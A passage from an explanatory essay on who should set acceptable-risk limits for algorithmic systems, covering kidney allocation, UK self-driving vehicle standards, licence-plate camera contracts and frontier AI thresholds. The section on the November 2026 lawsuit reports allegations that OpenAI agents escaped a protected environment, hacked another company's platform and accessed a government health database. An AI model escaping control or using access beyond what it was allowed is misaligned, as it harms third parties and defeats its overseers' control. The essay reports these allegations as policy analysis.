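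Patients' comments therefore supported a change that the government's lawyers might have forced anyway. Robinson concludes that public input was critical but that legal and political authorities limited what it could achieve. He relied on documents and interviews with ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee, so his account may reflect the insiders' view of how much they listened to the public.

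The debates also missed large problems. Kidneys went first to patients in the donor's local territory, and Stanford HAI reports that waits in some territories were up to 20 times as long as in others. Few people paid attention to the boundaries, and many transplant centres wanted to keep them. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung donated just across the state border could go to a New Jersey patient who needed it less. Her lawsuit moved the boundaries faster than years of consultation had. The national network changed the lung rule within about a week and replaced the kidney territories in 2021.

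Another problem was in a formula that doctors used before the ranking began. Patients who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 on the usual scale. A widely used equation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, because Black participants in the original research had, on average, better kidney function than their blood tests indicated. A Black patient with an unadjusted score of 18 therefore got a score of about 21 and could not yet start building up waiting time, while a white patient with the same blood test result could.

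In 2021 a task force of two kidney organisations recommended an equation without race, and in 2022 the transplant network banned the race adjustment. From January 2023 the network also required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to correct their waiting times. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had received an average of about two years of waiting-time credit. This correction helps only people who reach the list. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) points out that a transplant team must evaluate patients before they can join it, a step the ranking does not control.

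The network has since asked people for weights as well as comments. In early 2022, 431 people compared pairs of patient profiles to show which attributes should count most, according to the network's report (OPTN, 2022). The results were meant to help a committee choose which rules to simulate, so the participants had only an advisory role.

### A standard set by Parliament

A legislature can also write a threshold into law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The secretary must design them to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

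Before the Act, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland asked the public about three standards. The Scottish Law Commission published an analysis of the 89 answers:

| Standard | In favour | Supporters included |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 22 | A road safety charity, insurers |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 | A transport technology association |
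| Safer overall than the average driver | 24 | Mobileye, which develops driving systems; an association of injury lawyers |
| None of these alone | 38 | |

Respondents' views did not always follow whether they represented industry or victims. The injury lawyers feared that any standard stricter than the average would slow a technology that could prevent crashes, while several insurers wanted the stricter standard. Respondents also disagreed about which standard was strictest. The law firm BLM warned that beating the average may be easy because a few bad drivers cause most casualties. It also warned that an average can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable road users.

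The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that how safe automated vehicles must be is "essentially a political question" and left it to the government. Some respondents had objected that a minister lacks expertise and faces conflicting pressures. Those objections are a good reason to have specialists measure the risk, but not to let them set the limit.

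The government chose "competent and careful" as the standard for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% of respondents supported this and 39% did not, and that none of the opponents thought it too strict. Parliament then made it the minimum standard and left the details to the minister.

Those details were still in draft when the latest consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. Its ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards. The department argues that a higher standard would be hard to define and delay vehicles that could save lives.

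The draft also rejects a numerical target, because early fleets will be too small to prove that they meet one. This is clearly right for deaths. In 2022, 1,711 people died on British roads, over roughly 320 billion miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 560 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. Waymo's American cars had driven about a tenth of that distance without a human driver by January 2025. But the argument is weaker for common events such as running a red light, because a regulator could record enough of them much sooner.

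Few of the people most at risk have shaped these details. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises an earlier call for evidence and lists 80 responses, including 11 from safety and road user groups and 7 from developers and manufacturers, but none from disability groups. Respondents still asked whether the vehicles would recognise wheelchair users, and 85% of those who answered wanted a fairness principle. The draft therefore states that vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, but does not define "disproportionate".

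### Cities that ended camera contracts

In 2026 many American cities ended a dispute over cameras that read licence plates by dropping the supplier, Flock Safety. Its cameras record passing cars and alert police to plates on a wanted list. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Flock claims more than 12,000 customers, so most have stayed.

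The councils acted on different objections, neither of which better plate reading would have answered. *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Plymouth stopped using the cameras over data privacy. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its contract. Several members had changed their minds around the time the city learned that an officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

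*Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that 71% of the alerts about stolen cars and felonies in Roseville, California, in 2023 and 2024 came from misread plates. Flock called the figure a mischaracterisation and said that its cameras read more than 96% of plates correctly in the best conditions.

Both figures can be right. In an invented example, cameras scan 100,000 plates, 5 of which are on the wanted list, and misread 4% of the 100,000, or 4,000 plates. If 3 in every 1,000 misreadings happen to match a wanted plate, the police get about 12 false alerts and 5 true ones, so about 71% of the alerts are wrong.

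The buyer had useful knowledge because its officers saw which alerts were false. But Flock argued that Roseville had also contributed to the problem by using older cameras and placing them too high and too far from the road. The police disputed Flock's claim that performance had since improved. They said they had never stopped or arrested anyone because of a misread plate, so the errors mostly wasted their time. Such errors have harmed drivers elsewhere more seriously. The Institute for Justice, a legal group, has documented at least 27 wrongful stops, detentions or arrests.

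A city can act within weeks, and voters can remove councillors who choose badly. But its decision applies only within the city, so a driver whose own city has dropped the cameras can still pass one in the next town. Ending a contract also does not show whether the police will solve fewer crimes without the cameras.

### A community veto

None of these bodies has to obey the people the model affects. Giving those people a veto would change that. A veto is attractive mainly because it affects the bargaining even before anyone uses it. A developer that needs the claimants' consent has a reason to offer a softer consequence or a better model. The case for a veto is strongest where people cannot avoid the model and the benefits go to somebody else, because without a veto the developer can harm them and not compensate them.

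The objections are also strong. A veto can protect a bad existing process, and those who hold it may not speak for people who would gain from the model. A veto also encourages its holders to hold out for unrelated concessions. The risk of blocking a good model depends heavily on how many people must agree. Suppose that each member of a 20-person council has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly rejecting a good model. If any one member can block a model, the council will block 88% of good models, but if blocking takes a majority, it will block almost none.

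Australian law gives some communities a limited veto. Under a 1976 Act, the traditional owners of Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory can refuse mineral exploration. Their refusal normally lasts five years, after which a company can ask again, and the government can override it only in the national interest. But the owners cannot veto a mine that follows from exploration they allowed, so they must decide before they know what the company will find.

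Land has identifiable owners, but a benefits model scores different applicants every year. An agency could instead give an elected claimants' council the power to suspend a launch for, say, six months. The legislature could end the suspension early if it published its reasons. This would guarantee claimants an answer without letting a few people make a permanent decision for thousands of others.

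### What applies during the dispute

Whichever side prefers the temporary arrangement can win by waiting. In Austin, Waymo's cars kept running while the school district objected. In Britain the burden is on developers, because a self-driving vehicle needs official approval before it can operate. By June 2026, the government had listed no self-driving vehicles under the earlier 2018 law, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

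A contract can set the default outcome when the parties don't agree, as the camera disputes show. *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026) reports that Fort Wayne, Indiana, had to decide whether to continue when its contract came up for renewal, and its council voted 8–0 to stop. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council in Albany, California, rejected a replacement contract with fewer cameras three days before the old one ended. With no new contract, the authority to run the cameras ended with the old one. If a contract renews automatically, the same deadlock keeps the cameras on.

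A temporary arrangement can be a compromise. In the invented benefits example, the agency could use the model's strict setting until the decision-maker rules. Compared with leaving decisions to the caseworkers, this would be much better for the claimants by their own cost ratio (792 units of harm instead of 1,250) and hardly worse for the developer by its own (3,732 instead of 3,700). But the developer still wants the lenient setting, so the claimants can gain by dragging out the dispute. The interim terms therefore need an end date by which the decision-maker must rule.

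Interim use is harder to justify when the harm is permanent. An agency can pay a late benefit with interest, but it cannot undo the months a child spent apart from their parents. But a hospital that switches off a useful cancer detector during a dispute may also cause permanent harm.

### Who may reopen a decision

Appeals in standards bodies mostly examine procedure, and courts that review agencies seldom replace the agency's judgement with their own. People with new evidence of harm may therefore have nowhere to take it. British vehicle approval could leave the same gap. *Automated Vehicles* (2021), by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, discusses appeals by manufacturers whose vehicles fail, but not appeals by, for example, a cyclist who thinks the regulator should not have passed a vehicle.

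Some respondents also argued that the regulator should withdraw an approval only for a significant safety concern, even if a vehicle proves less safe than expected. This would protect companies from losing their investment over a small shortfall. But a vehicle could then stay on the road with a safety record that would have prevented its approval.

A dispute record could set rules like these, with time limits that the parties adjust to the case:

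| Reason to reopen | Who may ask | When |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker broke its own procedure | Either side | Within 30 days of the decision |
| New evidence about errors or harm | Anyone affected, the developer or the regulator | At any time, with an answer within 60 days |
| A change to the model, its setting or its use | The developer or deployer, which must report the change | Before the change |
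| A change in what people consider acceptable | Either side | When the approval expires |

Allowing the last reason only at the expiry date stops the losing side from reopening the same argument every month, while leaving room for opinion to change. Eleven years after the kidney rule took effect, *Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) renewed the argument for matching donors and recipients by age. It cites recent advances in transplantation, which are a reason to look again at the medical benefits, but the legal objection to age-matching would still need an answer.

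The parties should agree on what new evidence would trigger a response. Suppose the model may wrongly flag at most 2% of blameless applicants, and the agency checks 1,000 such applicants each month. A model exactly at the limit would wrongly flag 29 or more in about 3% of months. If 29 is the trigger, that model has roughly a 30% chance of reaching it by luck at least once a year. Reaching the trigger should therefore lead to a larger check before anyone suspends the model, unless the harm is too serious to allow a delay.

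The parties should also decide in advance what happens to people harmed under the old rule. Banning the race adjustment protected future kidney patients, but those already on the waiting list regained the years of waiting time they had lost only because the network ordered hospitals to review their records. A benefits agency that lowers its wrong-flag rate could likewise be required to find the people it wrongly flagged before the change, pay what it owes them and remove the flags from their files.

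## Setting limits when the whole public is affected

The most capable general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, could harm people who have never used them and can't opt out of the risks. A criminal might use one to shut down a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, or a model might cause damage that nobody asked for. Many of the worst outcomes have never happened, so the two sides can't count past errors as they could with benefit applications.

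### Two kinds of limit

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, the company must add stronger safeguards once a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of economic damage.

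They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

An invented example shows how a limit on public risk can be turned into a pass-fail criterion. Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts believe that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The model may then raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 200,000, a 50% increase. If 20% of novices can complete a crucial laboratory step unaided, and a group's chance of success rises in proportion to that share, the model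 fails if more than 30% can complete the step with its help. A trial with about 300 novices using the model and 300 working without it would usually detect a difference that large.

But if 200 groups are trying, the same risk threshold allows an increase of only 5%, from 20% of novices to 21%. Detecting that increase would take more than 25,000 people in each arm of a study. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of groups trying, which is why companies find it easier to test what a model can do.

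A capability threshold still depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. Most people can judge how much danger they would accept for a given benefit, even if they have no basis for an opinion on the laboratory step. A company that publishes only the capability threshold gives them little to respond to.

### Who sets the limits now

When a model could affect the whole public, AI companies mostly set the limits on its risks themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They would define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", so each company can largely choose whom to consult.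 The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", they involve the public in assessing risks, but they did not commit to involving it.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) came out, and the paper notes that new laws increasingly build on them. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law specifies how severe the harm must be but lets developers decide what probability of that harm is acceptable.

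The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it must write their own "acceptance criteria" for each large-scale risk, justify them, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Under the code, they define risk levels in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of the risk itself. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

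American officials have intervened more directly, with less explanation. In the summer of 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model's capabilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. The White House then announced a framework for such assessments but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check which acceptance threshold officials apply, or whether it is the same for every company.

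In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks them to commission outside safety checks. The accord had no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). On 3 December the White House gave six companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported. An auditor can check whether a company keeps to its limit, but someone still has to set that limit.

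### Whether companies ask anyone

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded five developers in July 2025 on how they decide what risk is tolerable. These are some of its scores:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines tolerable risk, at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| States both its probability and its severity in numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
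| Consults the public or seeks regulators' guidance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Justifies departures from other industries' norms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Would halt development if it lacked the required safeguards | 50% | 25% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

All five companies scored zero for consultation, even though guidance from a regulator would have counted. Graders can credit only what they can find, so a company that scored zero may still have asked for advice in private. Under the index's published weights, consultation makes up less than 1% of a company's total mark for risk management, so a company could ignore the public and still score well.

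A company can also state a number without committing to act on it. xAI scored highest for quantifying tolerable risk but only 10% for its policy on halting development. Since then, companies have "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to a review covered in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### What others would accept

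The fullest evidence on what outsiders want concerns who should set the limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert survey and a public consultation held between August and October 2024. Of the 379 experts invited, most of them from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, 166 took part. They rated their agreement with 98 statements, grouped under questions such as "Who should set thresholds?" and "How should thresholds be justified?"

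Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted limits that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and most thought a company should tell the public when a model exceeds one. They did not agree on how to justify any particular limit. The options included expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis, other industries' limits and people's preferences.

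Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds seem desirable. Their consultation was open to the public, but people who respond to an open call are not a random sample. The experts rated statements, so their answers do not establish a tolerable level of risk. Participants at a summit in Paris in February 2025 also wanted the public to help set thresholds, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI website. It lists how to measure the risks as one of the open questions.

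Predicting how likely a catastrophe is differs from deciding how much risk is acceptable, though the two can be confused. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A researcher who gives that estimate may think the highest acceptable chance is 5%, 0.001% or zero.

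A survey could ask the public for the missing number, using the method that Wernick and colleagues used for false alarms in Finland. The question might read: "A new model would speed up medical research by a year. Experts think it adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. Should the government allow it?" Each respondent would see a different probability, from perhaps 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million, and could answer that no risk is acceptable. The range has to be wide because the Finnish answers came close to the highest number of false alarms the survey offered. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, so the researchers should check whether answers change when they describe the same risk as one disaster in 100,000 years.

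### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Governments have already set numerical limits on catastrophic risks. American and European aviation regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They started from the historical record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Assuming that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, they divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for each.

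In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. That existing risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year.

Britain set its limits on risk to the public after a dispute over a new reactor at Sizewell. Following a 340-day inquiry, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish its views on tolerable risk for public discussion. The regulator did so in 1988 and revised the document after comments. It set the maximum tolerable risk to any member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and treated 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

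These numbers are hard to apply to AI. The British maximum was meant for the few people most exposed to a particular plant. Applied to all of Britain's 67 million people, it would allow about 6,700 deaths a year, nearly four times as many as on the roads. A limit on individual risk also ignores whether people die separately or together. If AI had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be within the range the British regulator called broadly acceptable, but many people would consider that chance much worse than 67 separate deaths a year.

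Measurement is another obstacle. Engineers can test an aircraft part until it breaks and calculate how its failure would affect the rest of the aircraft. AI developers have no accident record comparable to aviation's, and an attacker who fails with one method will try another. Schuett and colleagues presented experts with a list of challenges, including the possibility that other industries' thresholds do not apply to AI.

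However, nuclear regulators also began with poor estimates. A large American study of reactor accidents in 1975 put the risk very low, and a review three years later found that the study had understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still adopted safety goals in 1986, though by then commercial reactors had been running for almost 30 years. The comparison therefore supports making developers state and defend a number more than it supports copying one from another industry.

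### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best each company had that day, EconoTimes reports. The plaintiffs (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) also want to stop AI systems from running research into stronger ones on their own.

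The order would impose a capability threshold, but the plaintiffs argue for it on the basis of risk. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. allege that the companies themselves give "intolerably high odds" of extreme devastation. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

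Amodei's figure gives the order only limited support. It describes the future of AI as a whole, so it does not show how much of the danger comes from these companies' next models or how much a freeze would remove. Developers in China, for example, could continue during a freeze. Anthropic has long argued that careful developers should stay at the front of the field instead of leaving it to others. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that everyone else would share the consequences if that strategy fails. The insurance warning is not decisive either, since insurers would not fully cover nuclear accidents in the 1950s and Congress responded by capping the industry's liability.

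Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes the incidents cited in the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. They say OpenAI took days to notice. They also cite unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The requested freeze applies to more capable systems, so it would not by itself stop existing ones from doing such things again. The plaintiffs address existing systems separately by calling it unlawful to deploy systems that hack others or can escape control.

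The court would also need a way to measure "more capable". A new model might be better at mathematics than its predecessor and much less likely to break out of a test. A rule based on overall capability would fail it, while a rule based on how often models break out of tests might pass it.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that state governments have asked courts for different limits. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would settle who checks the models but not what result they must achieve. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight states sued to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That condition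 describes an outcome, but the parties would still need a test for it.

The nonprofits' case may end without a ruling on the risk. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If the court does not accept that as a loss, it can dismiss the case without considering whether the risk is tolerable. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November.

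### Experts, companies or the public

Companies know their own models best, but they profit from loose limits. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A company that adopts a strict limit alone can also lose customers to one that does not, while companies that adopt one together may be sued under competition law. AI users in two states are suing Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, claiming that a public agreement to "pace the frontier" breaks that law, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A legal limit that applied to every company would avoid both problems.

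Experts are better placed than anyone else to estimate the risk, although their estimates vary widely. But an expert can know that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster without knowing whether other people should have to live with that risk. Experts who work for developers, or hope to, also have a stake in the answer.

The best reason to let the public set the limit is that the public bears the risk. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and regulators answer, at least indirectly, to voters. The main objection is that people may react to vivid stories and overlook benefits that arrive slowly, such as better medicines. Voters could set a limit so strict that no developer could prove compliance, which would amount to a ban that nobody had openly debated. They could also set a limit that is too loose because they had never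 seen the harm.

Here too, different groups can do different parts of the work. A legislature could choose the risk threshold after seeing surveys of randomly chosen people. Independent experts could estimate the risk and publish their uncertainty, and companies could propose capability tests for a regulator to approve. The legislature would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof, since an estimate like the one in the invented example could be wrong by a factor of ten.

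No national legislature represents everyone at risk, however. If Americans accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that could spread across borders, people in Indonesia face it too, perhaps with less of the benefit. The 1944 Chicago Convention partly solves this problem for aviation. Under it, countries recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if they meet shared minimum standards. A country can turn away an aircraft that falls short of those standards, but it cannot keep out a virus that someone made abroad with a model's help.
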